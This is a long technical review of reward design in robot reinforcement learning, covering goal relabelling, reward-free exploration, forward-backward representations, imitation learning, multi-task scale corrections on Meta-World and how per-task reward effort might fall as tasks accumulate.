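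Wang and colleagues trained humanoids without specifying how they should move. With a 4-layer network, the robot fell or threw itself at the target. With 256 layers, it learned to get past a wall by propelling itself over the top or by sitting on the wall and moving across. These skills are remarkable for an agent that never received a reward for movement, but few people would want a robot that carries dishes to move this way.

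Order causes the same problem, because the final state doesn't show it. Likewise, a robot told to pass two pillars on the same side ends up in the same place whichever way it goes, so its final position can't show whether it obeyed. A goal can include some kinds of care, such as leaving a vase unbroken, but the final state won't show that the robot tipped over a cup and set it upright again.

One reply is to state the goal in words, since "carry the cup without tilting it" specifies how to do the task as well as the outcome. But this makes relabelling harder. A program can read an achieved position from the state, but when the goal is a sentence, a person or model has to watch the episode and describe what the robot did, including whether the cup tilted. A vision-language model could do this, but its descriptions could be wrong in the same ways as a learned judge's scores.

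Another reply is to let the agent infer the goal from an example. *Consistent Zero-Shot Imitation with Contrastive Goal Inference* (2025) does this, so a person can demonstrate a task instead of describing it. Its goals are still states, though, so from a demonstration of carrying a cup carefully, the agent would infer only where the cup should end up. A designer can also split a task into a series of goals or add a record of past events to the state, but either takes work for each task.

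The objection is therefore serious for household chores and much weaker for most Meta-World tasks.

### Exploring once for every reward

Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020), in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, asked whether an agent could gather all its experience before anyone chose a reward. Their method works in a world with a limited number of states:

1. For each state and each time step, the computer invents a reward of 1 for being in that state at that time, and learns policies that earn it.
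2. The agent runs randomly chosen policies from this collection and records what happens.
3. The computer uses the recordings to estimate how likely each action is to lead to each state.
4. When someone supplies a reward, the computer plans a good policy from these estimates, with no further practice.

Some states are nearly impossible to reach, and the agent could waste unlimited time trying. Jin and colleagues proved that the agent can ignore these states, because a state that no policy is likely to reach can hardly affect the total reward. The same recordings then work for any number of rewards, including ones that someone writes after seeing the results of earlier ones.

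The price depends on the number of states S, the number of actions A, the episode length H and the permitted shortfall in total reward ε. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the number of episodes is:

- for one reward known in advance: SAH²/ε²
- for every possible reward: at least S²AH²/ε²

Preparing for every possible reward takes at least S times as much work as learning one task, where S is the number of states. With 1,000 states, this preparation would save work only after about 1,000 rewards. Designing rewards by trial and error reaches that number with fewer tasks, because each revision counts as a new reward. For example, 50 tasks with five revisions each would make 250 rewards.

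A robot arm has far too many states for this to be practical. Dividing each of seven joint angles into ten ranges gives 10 million states before counting any objects. Jin and colleagues showed that exploration and reward can be separated in principle, and how much exploration this requires. A practical method has to use the similarities between states.

### Turning a reward into a task vector

Touati and Ollivier (2021), in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*, do this with a method called forward-backward representations. It starts from the fact that a policy's expected return is a sum over the states it will visit. Let M(s, a, s′) be the expected number of future visits to state s′ after taking action a in state s, with later visits discounted. Then

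expected return = sum over s′ of M(s, a, s′) × r(s′)

M depends on the robot and its surroundings but not on the reward, so the agent can learn it in advance. A full table of M would be enormous. The method approximates it with two shorter lists of numbers, F and B, whose product indicates how often the agent will visit s′ relative to how common s′ is in the recorded data:

M(s, a, s′) ≈ [F(s, a, z) · B(s′)] × (share of s′ in the data)

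B(s′) describes the features of a state, and F describes the future that an action leads to. The task vector z tells the policy which task to do. During training, the computer picks values of z at random, so it needs no rewards. When a reward arrives, the computer calculates

z = average over recorded states of r(s′) × B(s′)

and the policy then takes whichever action has the highest value of F(s, a, z) · z, which approximates the expected return.

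In an invented example with two features and four recorded states, the reward is 1 when a cube is on the right of a table and −1 when it is on the floor.

| Recorded state | Features B | Reward | Reward × features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cube on the left | (1, 0) | 0 | (0, 0) |
| Cube in the middle | (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | (0, 0) |
| Cube on the right | (0, 1) | 1 | (0, 1) |
| Cube on the floor | (−1, −1) | −1 | (1, 1) |

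The average of the last column is z = (0.25, 0.5). If pushing right has F = (0.2, 0.9) and pushing left has F = (0.9, 0.2), their scores are 0.50 and 0.33, so the robot pushes right. If the reward of 1 moves to the left side, z becomes (0.5, 0.25) and the two scores swap. (In the real method F also changes with z, but the example leaves this out.)

So the method still needs a reward to name the task. What it removes is the training run, and this makes the reward much easier to write:

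- **Revisions are cheap.** Someone who dislikes the robot's behaviour can change the formula and recalculate an average, whereas each revision of a Meta-World reward might take 20 million steps to test.
- **Scale matters less.** Multiplying a reward by 100 doesn't change which policy is best, and no other task's reward enters the average.
- **Privileged state is acceptable.** The computer can evaluate the reward on states recorded in a simulator, and the robot then needs only z.
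- **The reward doesn't have to guide exploration.** But it must be nonzero in at least some recorded states. If the drawer is closed in every recording, a sparse reward for an open drawer gives a z of zero.

The method can also express some kinds of caution, such as reaching a target while avoiding lava or other forbidden states. To do this, Touati and Ollivier take the features of the target and subtract λ times the features of each forbidden state, where λ is a constant that someone has to choose.

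Touati and Ollivier proved that with perfect training the resulting policy is optimal for every reward. If the numbers of states and actions are finite, an exact solution exists once there are more features than combinations of state and action. With fewer features, some information is lost, and any reward uncorrelated with the features is treated as zero. About 100 features were enough for navigation in their experiments, but the method tended to blur fine local details of the reward, which is a drawback for precise manipulation. They also say that the method doesn't solve exploration and may not give the best performance on any particular reward.

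### Humanoids that accept a reward as a prompt

The best-known recent uses of learning without task rewards are for humanoid robots. Researchers call an agent trained this way a behavioural foundation model. *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (2026) defines this as an agent that trains without rewards in one fixed decision process and can then immediately produce nearly optimal policies for a broad family of rewards.

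*A Survey of Behavior Foundation Model* (2025) describes Motivo, a model that can make a simulated humanoid copy a motion, reach a pose or maximise a reward without further training. *BFM-Zero* (2025) trains a humanoid controller that accepts similar prompts. The controller learns in a simulator without rewards, and unlabelled recordings of human movement help keep its behaviour close to natural motion. It therefore avoids rewards during training partly by relying on human data, though nobody has to collect that data separately for each task. In *P-BFM* (2026), the task vector specifies the intended behaviour, and the policy adapts the movement to the terrain the robot senses.

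These are strong results for controlling a body, but they don't extend to handling objects. *Latent Jacobian Steer* (2026) points out that BFM-Zero's features describe only the robot's joints and the positions, orientations and velocities of its body parts. A reward that depends on a cube, a door or a contact force can't be written as a function of those features, so "open the door" is not a usable prompt, though "raise the left hand to 1.5 metres" is.

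Adding the door to the features would require training with doors. The definition's "fixed decision process" is therefore an important restriction. The model can handle a new reward with almost no further training, but it may need to be trained again for a new kind of object.

### Copying people

Imitation learning needs neither a reward nor a goal state. In its simplest form, people record demonstrations, and the policy learns to give a high probability to the action a that the person took in each state s:

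loss = average over recorded steps of −log π(a|s)

This formula is the same for every task. Demonstrations can also show what order to do things in and how to do them. For example, a person who carries a cup carefully shows how to carry it as well as where it should go. For these reasons, many developers now start with imitation, training large vision-language-action models, which take camera images and an instruction and output movements.

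This approach requires developers to supply demonstrations. According to USC's *From Generalists to Specialists*, even the best of these models struggle when the task or surroundings change slightly, and they still need a lot of data to learn a new task. World Labs similarly says in *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026) that each new task or environment can demand "substantial manual effort", though it sells an alternative.

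Reliability is the other weakness. If a policy has a 1% chance of an unrecoverable mistake at each of 50 steps, it completes the task 61% of the time. To reach 95%, the chance per step has to fall to 0.1%. More demonstrations of success may not help much, because a skilled person rarely gets into the awkward positions the robot needs to recover from. In one remedy, DAgger, a person corrects the robot in the situations it gets into and adds the corrections to the training data. This works, but it takes human time for every task.

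Developers return to reinforcement learning after imitation because it lets the robot practise recovering from its own mistakes. The policies that RoboReward and Robometer improved were first trained by imitation. But something has to score the practice, and USC lists this need among the obstacles to reinforcement learning on real robots.

### Imitation first, then practice in simulation

In *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, Kyle Vedder argues that robotics will follow the path of language models. Developers first trained those models to imitate web text, then higher-quality text, and finally used reinforcement learning on problems such as mathematics and coding. Vedder says that imitation alone left the models prone to confident guessing, and that scoring them on results mostly fixed this.

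Vedder describes robotics as still in the imitation stages, with no equivalent of the web to learn from. He expects imitation followed by human correction to be too unreliable, and calls it untenable for people to correct a robot by hand on every new task. Vedder instead proposes building simulations of real scenes, training a policy in them with reinforcement learning, and transferring it back to the robot.

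The analogy is weakest on the source of the rewards. A program can score thousands of mathematics problems by comparing final answers with the correct ones, and a coding problem can come with its own tests. Robot tasks have no common answer format. Stanford's course notes *Sim2Real Robot Learning* list task definitions and reward code among the things a robot-learning framework adds to a simulator, so somebody has to write them. Shi's *From Sim2Real 1.0 to 4.0 for Humanoid Whole Body Control* includes "tedious" reward tuning among the faults of training in simulation.

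Still, imitation makes the rewards easier to write. A policy that succeeds in 20% of episodes takes five attempts on average to reach its first success, compared with 10,000 for the untrained policy imagined earlier. A sparse reward may then be enough, and the simulator provides the object positions that the success test needs. Under Vedder's plan, each task could require only a simulated scene and a success test, and a language model could draft the test.

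However, *From Simulation to Reality*, a thesis on training robots in simulation, covers tasks for which a reward alone isn't enough. For example, two simulated hands could learn to play piano pieces from sheet music once experts had marked which finger should play each note.

The plan also depends on the simulation being accurate. In *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026) notes that the company Figure trained a robot to walk in simulation and transferred the policy to the real robot unchanged, but that this approach has worked less well for many other tasks. In *Practice Makes Precise*, Docca (2026) reports that researchers are now using simulation for finer work such as aligning gears and connecting cables, though Docca writes for NVIDIA, which makes the simulators.

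If simulated scenes become easy to make, writing the success tests will be a larger share of the remaining work. World Labs describes a system that turns one physical task into many simulated worlds. One test could serve every version of that task, but a different task would need its own.

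## Do better learning algorithms remove the need for carefully built rewards?

Meta-World's developers wrote a second set of rewards, V2, partly because the scales of the first set, V1, varied widely across tasks. Some researchers think the learning algorithm should handle these differences. They argue that multi-task training fails mainly because one network has to learn from many tasks at once, and that a better algorithm or a larger network could learn from rewards that nobody has matched to each other. The evidence supports them on reward scale, but nearly all of it comes from experiments in which people had already written a reward for every task and a simulator supplied its inputs.

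### How one task comes to dominate

Most algorithms tested on Meta-World train two networks, an actor and a critic. The actor is the policy, and the critic predicts the return the robot will earn from its current situation. These predictions determine which actions the actor is trained to take more often. In multi-task training, all the tasks usually share one critic, which learns by reducing the squared difference between its predictions and the returns it should have predicted.

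Consider again a task that pays 1,200 per step, as V1's pick-and-place does on success, and one that pays 10. With a discount factor of 0.99, a robot that earns the same reward at every step has a return of up to 100 times that reward. Suppose the critic's prediction is 10% too low for both tasks:

| | Task paying 1,200 | Task paying 10 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return | 120,000 | 1,000 | 120 |
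| Error | 12,000 | 100 | 120 |
| Squared loss | 144,000,000 | 10,000 | 14,400 |

The critic is equally inaccurate on both tasks, but reducing its error on the first task by 1% lowers the total loss almost 290 times as much as eliminating its error on the second. Training therefore adjusts the shared network almost entirely to suit the first task.

*TOPPO* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) measured this imbalance in a multi-task version of PPO by comparing the sizes of the gradients, which are the changes each task would make to the network's weights. Across ten tasks, the largest critic gradient was typically 497 times the smallest. For the actor the ratio was only 4.1, because the algorithm already rescales the actor's training signal within each task.

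They used the V2 rewards, so putting rewards in a common range evidently doesn't make the gradients equal. One likely reason is that a task the robot has solved gives a reward of about 10 per step, while one it has barely started gives close to 0.1, so the returns can still differ by a factor of 100.

Li and colleagues describe how this imbalance can sustain itself. The robot learns a few easy tasks early, and their large gradients shape the critic's features. The critic then makes biased predictions for the harder tasks, which push the actor's updates in the wrong direction. The actor collects less useful episodes on those tasks, so the critic has even less to learn from. In their experiments, plain PPO averaged 78.5% success across MT50's 50 tasks but only 6.6% on the ten where it did worst.

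### Ways to correct the scale

PopArt, which Hessel and colleagues applied to multi-task training in 2018, makes the correction inside the critic. For each task i, it keeps a running mean μᵢ and standard deviation σᵢ of the returns the critic should predict. The shared network outputs a normalised number z, which the program converts into a return:

V = σᵢz + μᵢ

The network trains on the normalised target (return − μᵢ)/σᵢ. Suppose returns have a mean of 60,000 and a standard deviation of 30,000 on one task, and 500 and 250 on another. A return of 90,000 on the first task and one of 750 on the second both become 1.

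The mean and standard deviation change as the robot improves, which would shift all of the task's predictions. PopArt therefore adjusts the final weights at each update so that the new output z′ satisfies

σ′z′ + μ′ = σz + μ

and the predicted return stays the same. In an early snapshot of training on ten tasks, Li and colleagues found that PopArt reduced the spread in the critic's gradients from 9,864-fold to 27-fold.

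Cho, Park and colleagues (2025), in *ARS*, rescale the rewards themselves, using each task's past rewards. They also reset the network's weights periodically, which they describe as a way to prevent overfitting to easy tasks. They built the method on soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that stores past experience and reuses it for training. In published scores collected by Li and colleagues, SAC had a success rate of 47.6% on MT50 and ARS had 65.9%. ARS adds both rescaling and resets to SAC, so this comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

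PCGrad, from 2020, addresses a different problem. Two tasks may need to change the same weights in opposite directions, which happens when the product of their gradients, gᵢ · gⱼ, is negative. PCGrad then removes the conflicting part of each gradient:

gᵢ ← gᵢ − (gᵢ · gⱼ / |gⱼ|²) gⱼ

Suppose one task's gradient would change two weights by (120, 0) and another's by (−1, 1). Their sum is (119, 1), which moves the first weight far in the wrong direction for the second task. PCGrad replaces the two gradients with (60, 60) and (0, 1), which add up to (60, 61). The combined change no longer harms the second task, but it still helps the first far more. PCGrad therefore prevents tasks with large gradients from undoing the progress of tasks with small ones, but it doesn't put them on the same scale.

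PCGrad's results have been mixed. With V1, it raised SAC's success rate on MT50 from 31.9% to 45.8%. In *Benchmarking Massively Parallelized Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Robotics Tasks*, Joshi, Xu and colleagues (2025) combined it with PPO in a faster simulator. The combination reached 59.7%, compared with 63.3% for PPO alone, a difference within the uncertainty of the two estimates. FAMO, which adjusts the weight of each task during training, reached 74.5% in the same experiment.

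### Larger critics that predict categories

In *Bigger, Regularized, Categorical*, Nauman, Cygan and colleagues (2025) make the strongest case for solving the problem with network design. They make three changes to SAC. The critic is much larger and has normalisation layers that keep its training stable. The task label becomes a short list of numbers that the network learns, so similar tasks can end up with similar labels. The critic also predicts probabilities for 101 possible returns, evenly spaced from −10 to 10, instead of a single number.

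The last change limits how far one task can dominate. With a squared loss, the gradient at the critic's output grows with the error. With categories, it is the difference between the predicted and correct probability of each return, which can never exceed 1. Returns must fit between −10 and 10 for this to work, so the program rescales each task's rewards:

r ← 10r / (Gᵢ + λᵢ)

Here Gᵢ is the largest absolute return seen so far on task i, and λᵢ allows for the bonus that SAC gives for varied behaviour. Without λᵢ, a reward of 1,200 on a task whose largest return is 120,000 becomes 0.1, as does a reward of 10 on a task whose largest return is 1,000.

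Nauman and colleagues tested every combination of the three changes on nine humanoid tasks, such as walking, crawling and climbing stairs. By their calculation, the larger critic accounted for about 60% of the improvement. Gradients also conflicted less often as the critic grew, so the researchers suggest that corrections like PCGrad may be unnecessary for critics above a certain size. With all three changes, one network trained on many tasks did at least as well as separate networks trained on one task each. On 20 harder humanoid tasks, it matched the best single-task method with one-fortieth as many updates.

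A better learning algorithm has already made one reward adjustment unnecessary. According to *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Joshi and colleagues multiplied Meta-World's dense rewards by 0.01 in their benchmark to improve multi-task training. The 2026 paper uses a categorical critic and restores the original scale.

Automatic rescaling makes tasks comparable, but it doesn't balance the terms within one task's reward. In the invented driving reward, a successful trip earns 100 and a crash loses 1 million. After rescaling, the trip is worth 0.001 and the crash −10, while the critic's possible returns are spaced 0.2 apart. The critic can represent a difference of 0.001 by shifting a little probability from one value to the next, but that difference would be hard to learn, so the designer still has to choose a crash penalty that works.

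### The same algorithms on two sets of rewards

The most direct way to test how much the rewards matter is to change them while keeping the algorithm fixed. McLean and colleagues did this in *Meta-World+*, training several SAC-based methods with both the V1 and V2 rewards. Three of these methods share a network between tasks in different ways. Soft Modularization learns how to route each task through a set of shared modules, PaCo gives each task its own mixture of shared parameter sets, and MOORE combines the outputs of several expert networks. For each configuration, *Meta-World+* reports the interquartile mean (the average of the middle half of the results) over ten random seeds.

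| Method | MT10, V1 | MT10, V2 | MT50, V1 | MT50, V2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft Modularization | 71.4% | 84.9% | 60.6% | 65.8% |
| PaCo | 26.2% | 73.6% | 18.6% | 58.4% |
| MOORE | 61.4% | 83.2% | 61.2% | 65.3% |

Every method scored higher with V2, but the gains varied widely. PaCo gained 47 percentage points on MT10 and 40 on MT50, while Soft Modularization gained 14 and 5. (MOORE's gain on MT50 is uncertain because another table in the paper gives its V2 score as 72.0%.) Some algorithms are evidently much more sensitive to the rewards than others, which supports the view that a better algorithm can compensate for poorly matched rewards.

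The experiment also shows how mixing the two sets of rewards invalidated published comparisons. MOORE's developers reported 88.7% on MT10 for their own method, trained on V2, and 71.8% for Soft Modularization, trained on V1. When McLean and colleagues trained both on V2, Soft Modularization scored slightly higher than MOORE. Most of the apparent progress from one architecture to the next had come from the change in rewards.

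PCGrad's published scores of 90% on MT10 and 70% on MT50 raise a similar problem. McLean and colleagues got only 70.5% and 45.8%. They suspect that the original experiments used an early version of Meta-World that is no longer available.

McLean and colleagues think V2 probably works better because its rewards have similar scales across tasks, which makes returns easier for the critic to predict. They point out that the critic's loss was much lower with V2. This is weak evidence, because smaller returns would lower the loss even if the critic were no more accurate. When returns are 120 times smaller, the same percentage error gives a squared loss 14,400 times smaller.

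The two sets differ in more than scale. V2's developers adjusted its rewards until PPO could learn the tasks, so V2 may work better partly because it gives better guidance.

### How much of the difference is scale

Li and colleagues came closer to separating the effect of the rewards' scale from the effect of their guidance. They trained PPO on MT50 with both sets of rewards and added corrections to the critic, including PopArt and layer normalisation, which keeps the signals inside a network at a steady size. The full method also reweights the critic's gradients and applies PCGrad to the actor.

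| Version of PPO | MT50, V1 | MT50, V2 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 45.2% | 78.5% |
| With layer normalisation | 64.3% | 87.5% |
| With layer normalisation and PopArt | 76.5% | 88.9% |
| Full method | 79.3% | 90.9% |

(The V1 figures are interquartile means and the V2 figures are ordinary means. Where Li and colleagues report both for V2, they differ by 0.3 points at most.)

Adding PopArt raised the success rate by about 12 points with V1 but only about 1 point with V2. This is expected if PopArt corrects differences in scale, since V2's developers had already removed most of them by hand. The difference is good evidence that an algorithm can do this part of the reward designer's work.

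If two tasks have gradients at right angles with lengths of 10 and 1, the average points almost entirely in the first task's direction. FairGrad, the reweighting method, divides each gradient by its length in this case, so both tasks have equal influence. Li and colleagues proved that multiplying any task's gradient by a positive constant does not change the combined update in the version of FairGrad they use.

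With V1, FairGrad did not solve the scale problem without PopArt. Adding it to layer normalisation lowered the success rate slightly, from 64.3% to 62.0%, probably because the critic still had to output very large returns for some tasks and small ones for others. PopArt helps by changing the numbers the network has to predict.

With plain PPO, V2 leads V1 by 33 points. With the full method it leads by about 12, so even the best corrections closed only roughly two thirds of the gap. The remaining gap may reflect the guidance V2 provides, although V2 also has an advantage here because its developers tuned it with PPO. Plain PPO with V2 did about as well as the full method with V1.

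### Is the network too small?

In early Meta-World results, multi-task SAC succeeded 68.3% of the time on MT10 but only 38.5% on MT50. The network may have been large enough for 10 tasks but too small for 50. McLean and colleagues saw a similar decline when they trained the same SAC-based agent on 10, 25 and 50 tasks. They considered plasticity loss, in which a network gradually becomes less able to learn, but earlier work had found that training on more tasks reduces it. They concluded that the decline was "likely a network capacity issue".

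Other results fit this explanation. McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning Enables Parameter Scaling* that new multi-task architectures have improved results mainly because they have more parameters. For example, a version of ARS with layer normalisation went from 78.3% to 88.9% on MT50 when its network grew from 2.6 million to 16.3 million parameters.

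But Li and colleagues reached 90.9% with 717,000 parameters, so a network doesn't have to be large to represent good policies for all 50 tasks. PaCo scored 18.6% with V1 despite having 33.9 million parameters. The early decline in SAC's performance could therefore have come largely from the way the critic learned, even if a larger network would also have helped.

To test the critic's role, Joshi and colleagues removed it, ran each episode to its end and used the actual returns in place of the critic's predictions. On their version of MT50, the success rate rose from 63.3% to 74.5%. The policy network and rewards were the same, so the critic must have been limiting the original version's performance. Actual returns vary a lot from one episode to the next, so this method needs many episodes, which a fast simulator can supply.

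The critic's size may still affect how quickly an agent learns. Nauman and colleagues trained on Meta-World for 500,000 steps per task, a quarter of the 2 million that Li and colleagues used. Across 80 tasks, including Meta-World's, Nauman's group found that larger critics needed fewer steps to reach the same performance, even beyond a billion parameters. A large critic is therefore most valuable where practice is hard to get, as on a real robot.

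### What the algorithm cannot supply

None of these corrections provides guidance that the reward lacks. If a robot never succeeds under a sparse reward, every return on that task is 0. PopArt subtracts a mean of 0 and divides by the smallest standard deviation the program allows (0.01 in Li and colleagues' version), so the result is still 0. PCGrad and FairGrad can only adjust gradients that carry some information about the task.

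Joshi and colleagues saw this effect in practice on 20 obstacle-course tasks for a simulated four-legged robot. They describe the rewards as sparse, although the robot earns reward for moving towards the next waypoint. It gets no extra reward for skills such as jumping or climbing. On the harder courses, plain PPO completed 54.5% of the route on average. Gradient corrections raised this to at most 56.0%, and the best special architecture reached 58.7%. Plain PPO completed 68.1% when the robot started each task on easy terrain and moved to harder terrain as it improved.

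This approach, called curriculum learning, doesn't require a more detailed reward, but someone has to define what makes each task easier or harder. For these courses, the benchmark's designers had written a rule for each type of terrain that turns a difficulty level into measurements such as the height of a box. Curriculum learning therefore replaces some of the work of writing rewards with work on the tasks.

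Nauman and colleagues provide the best evidence that better algorithms can remove this need. They trained a simulated hand to manipulate 85 objects using only sparse rewards. However, these tasks are very similar. The trained policy still performed satisfactorily when it was given a new object and the learned label of a randomly chosen old one. With tasks this similar, successes with easy objects can teach the network how to handle difficult ones. Learning to turn a mug in its hand would help a robot much less with opening a drawer.

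The algorithms also don't make a reward observable, and in all these Meta-World experiments the simulator supplied exact positions. A larger critic could learn from camera images, and Nauman and colleagues trained one on images from 26 video games. But those games supplied a score to use as the reward, and a real robot has no such source.

Changing the robot can also mean revising the rewards. When Joshi and colleagues rebuilt Meta-World in their simulator, they replaced the Sawyer arm with a Franka and had to tune the reward for each of the 50 tasks so that a robot could learn the task. Even with seven multi-task methods available, they had to make each task solvable on its own before training on all of them together.

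Better algorithms can handle differences in reward scale between tasks, so adding a 51st task would no longer require rescaling the rewards for the first 50. A person or an automated system must still give the new task a reward that the robot can observe and learn from.

### An experiment that would separate the causes

No published comparison fully separates scale, guidance and network size, because V1 and V2 differ in both scale and guidance. A cleaner experiment would train on four sets of rewards:

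| | Similar scales | Very different scales |
|---|---|---|
| **V1's guidance** | V1, with each reward divided by its maximum and multiplied by 10 | V1 as written |
| **V2's guidance** | V2 as written | V2, with each reward multiplied by a constant to match V1's maximum for that task |

Rescaling a task's reward leaves its best policy unchanged, so any difference between the two columns would come from scale, and any difference between the rows would come mainly from guidance. Researchers could train PPO with and without PopArt on all four sets, using both a small and a large network. If PopArt fully corrects for scale, the two columns should give equal results with PopArt. If the rows still differ with the large network, network capacity can't fully explain V1's poor results.

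The experiment would need 16 configurations with ten seeds each, or 160 runs. Li and colleagues report that one MT50 run with their small network takes about 24 hours on a single consumer graphics card. At that speed, eight cards could finish in 20 days, though the large networks would take longer.

Two more experiments would test the limits of better algorithms. Rewarding the agent only when it completes a task would show how many of the 50 tasks it can learn without guidance along the way, and whether training on all of them together helps. Computing rewards from camera-based estimates of object positions, while still giving the policy the exact positions, would show how much performance depends on measuring the reward accurately.

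## Does the work per task fall as tasks accumulate?

The argument that writing rewards limits the number of tasks assumes that the fiftieth reward takes about as much work as the first. Supporters of learned judges expect that a large effort at the start will make later tasks cheap. The difference between these views can be written as a simple cost model:

total hours = F + cN

Here F is the work done once, c is the additional work for each task, and N is the number of tasks. Writing rewards by hand has a small F and a large c, while training a general reward model has a large F and, if the model works, a small c.

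### When a shared judge pays off

Suppose writing a reward by hand takes 20 hours, while a shared judge takes 2,000 hours to build plus 4 hours for each task. These figures are invented, since nobody seems to have published real ones.

| Tasks | Hours by hand | Hours with the judge | Judge's hours per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1,000 | 2,200 | 44 |
| 125 | 2,500 | 2,500 | 20 |
| 500 | 10,000 | 4,000 | 8 |
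| 2,000 | 40,000 | 10,000 | 5 |

The judge breaks even when N = F/(20 − c), which is 2,000/16 = 125 tasks. It would take more work than it saves on a benchmark the size of Meta-World, but would save most of the work for a household robot.

The result depends heavily on c. If each task needs 12 hours of checking and correction instead of 4, the break-even point doubles to 250 tasks, and at 20 hours the judge never saves time. F matters less to anyone who can use an existing judge. Liang and colleagues released Robometer for anyone to download, and Huang and colleagues did the same with RynnValue. If installing such a model takes 80 hours, it breaks even after five tasks.

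The average work per task falls in this example only because more tasks share the fixed work. The 2,000th task still takes 4 hours, like the first. For the work to become negligible, c has to fall, so finished tasks must make the next one easier.

### Fewer questions for each new task

The clearest evidence that the work per task can fall as tasks accumulate comes from rewards learned from people's preferences. A person watches two short clips of the robot and picks the better one, and a network learns a reward that agrees with these choices. No one has to write a reward formula, but the network can need many answers. PEBBLE, an earlier method, used up to 50,000 on a single Meta-World task, with a program answering in place of a person.

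Hejna and Sadigh (2022), in *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, trained the reward network on ten earlier tasks first. They used meta-learning, but to adapt the reward to a new task instead of the policy. The method looks for starting weights ψ that minimise

sum over earlier tasks i of L(ψ − α∇L(ψ, Dᵢ), Dᵢ)

where Dᵢ is the set of answers for task i, L is the penalty for disagreeing with them and α is the size of a learning step. The expression in the brackets is the network after one step of learning on task i. Training therefore favours weights that become a good reward for any of the ten tasks after very little adjustment. On a new task, the network returns to these weights after every batch of answers and adapts again using all the answers so far.

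Hejna and Sadigh tested this on six other Meta-World tasks, using one-twentieth as many answers as PEBBLE's largest budgets allowed. That meant 200 answers for closing a window and 2,500 for sweeping a puck into a hole. On five of the six, the robot eventually did as well as one trained on Meta-World's own reward. PEBBLE learned almost nothing with so few answers.

The new budgets are small enough for a person to meet. One expert user gave 64 answers for closing a window in about 45 minutes, and 100 for closing a door in about an hour. Those times include waiting, and the user was training four policies at once in each session. At an assumed 10 seconds per answer, the hardest of the six tasks would still take seven hours.

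The saving depends on a lot of earlier work, though. The ten earlier tasks had 25 variations each, with 6,000 comparisons per variation, for a total of 1.5 million comparisons. At 10 seconds each, a person would need about 4,200 hours to answer them. A program answered them instead, using rewards that Meta-World's developers had already written. The experiment therefore shows that ten hand-written rewards can reduce the work of specifying an eleventh, but not that people can do without the first ten.

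Hejna and Sadigh used ten earlier tasks throughout their Meta-World experiments, so the results also don't show whether the saving keeps growing as tasks accumulate. They expect learning the reward from scratch to work better for a task very unlike the earlier ones. Even for closing a door, they suspect that the earlier tasks constrained the new reward too much. Their reward encouraged the robot to grasp the handle first, when it could have slammed its arm into the door.

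### Learning the shared part of the reward once

Some of what people want from a robot is the same in every task. It should move at a sensible speed, handle fragile things gently and not waste electricity. Glazer, Navon and colleagues (2024), in *Multi Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Common Sense Reward*, split the reward for task t accordingly:

reward for task t = task-specific reward + common-sense reward

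They assume the first part is known and learn the second from expert demonstrations using inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from behaviour. In their version, a classifier learns to tell the expert's steps from the agent's, and the agent gets more reward for steps that look like the expert's. All tasks share the part of the classifier that becomes the common-sense reward.

To check the result, Glazer and colleagues invented two common-sense rewards for Meta-World and trained experts on them. One of these rewards asks the robot to move its hand at a particular speed. They then tried to recover it from increasingly varied demonstrations:

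| Demonstrations | How well the learned reward worked |
|---|---|
| One task, one goal position | Correlation of 0.18 with the true reward; a new agent failed to learn the right speed even on the same task |
| One task, five goal positions | New agents reached 82–93% of the target speed on the same task, but only 20–50% on other tasks |
| Six tasks, five goal positions each | Correlation of 0.88 with the true reward on an unseen task |

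On the unseen task, an agent trained with the last of these rewards succeeded 98.9% of the time and moved at an average speed of 0.69, compared with 0.81 for the expert and 0.32 for an agent that had only the task's own reward. This is good evidence that some parts of a reward are easier to learn from many tasks than from one, and that later tasks can reuse them without extra work. Learning from many tasks is especially useful for rewarding how a task is done, which a goal state can't specify.

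In the experiment, trained agents supplied 10,000 demonstrations per task. At a minute each, a person would need 167 hours to record them for a single task. The two common-sense rewards were also very simple, and a reward for handling fragile things gently would be much harder to infer.

The larger limitation is that someone still has to supply the task-specific part. Glazer and colleagues argue that this is fairly easy, because a computer vision model could check whether a household robot has finished a chore. But MT-Opt's success detector needed about 5,000 labelled images per task, which suggests that it isn't easy. In their experiments, Glazer and colleagues used Meta-World's hand-written dense reward as the task-specific part.

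### Reusing pieces of reward code

Designers who write rewards as code can reuse parts of it. Meta-World adapted one template to many tasks in its first set of rewards and built the second set from similar geometric conditions. A language model could also reuse parts of the reward code it writes.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MLREF*, built a system that stores reward code as separate named modules, such as a term for approaching an object. Each reward is a weighted sum of modules:

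R(s, a) = w₁m₁(s, a) + w₂m₂(s, a) + …

After each round of training, a language model adds, deletes or rewrites modules. Each module's weight depends partly on the language model's assessment and partly on how closely the module's value correlated with the robot's performance. If every new version does much worse than the best so far, the system goes back to the previous set of modules.

MLREF had a higher average score than Eureka and RF-Agent on 17 simulated tasks, with about 80 training runs per task for each method. But it was the best of the three on only six tasks, and one cabinet-opening task with a poor expert reward accounts for more than half of its average on the seven tasks that Liu and colleagues class as locomotion. Removing its store of modules lowered the score on two of the three tasks they checked, including block stacking, where it fell from 0.31 to 0.09.

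This reuse happens between rounds of work on one task. MLREF starts every new task with an empty store, so its results don't show whether the seventeenth task took less work than the first. The system would make this easy to test: someone could keep the modules from 16 tasks, start the seventeenth with them and count how many training runs that saves. A module for approaching a handle would probably help with both drawers and doors. The search would still have to find the right weights for the new task, and that may take most of the training runs.

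### What general models leave for people to do

A general reward model should benefit from earlier tasks more directly, because one network learns from all of them. Consistent with this, RynnValue's predictions on unseen tasks kept improving as Huang and colleagues increased the share of training tasks it learned from, from 1% to 100%.

Liang and colleagues fine-tuned Robometer on about 11,000 recordings of robot failures and corrections from 16 tasks. Its ability to rank attempts, measured by Kendall's τ, rose from 0.44 to 0.80. Robometer's base vision-language model, which had the same fine-tuning but not the earlier training, reached only 0.10. Earlier training on other tasks therefore made the new data far more useful, but Robometer still needed that data to reach 0.80.

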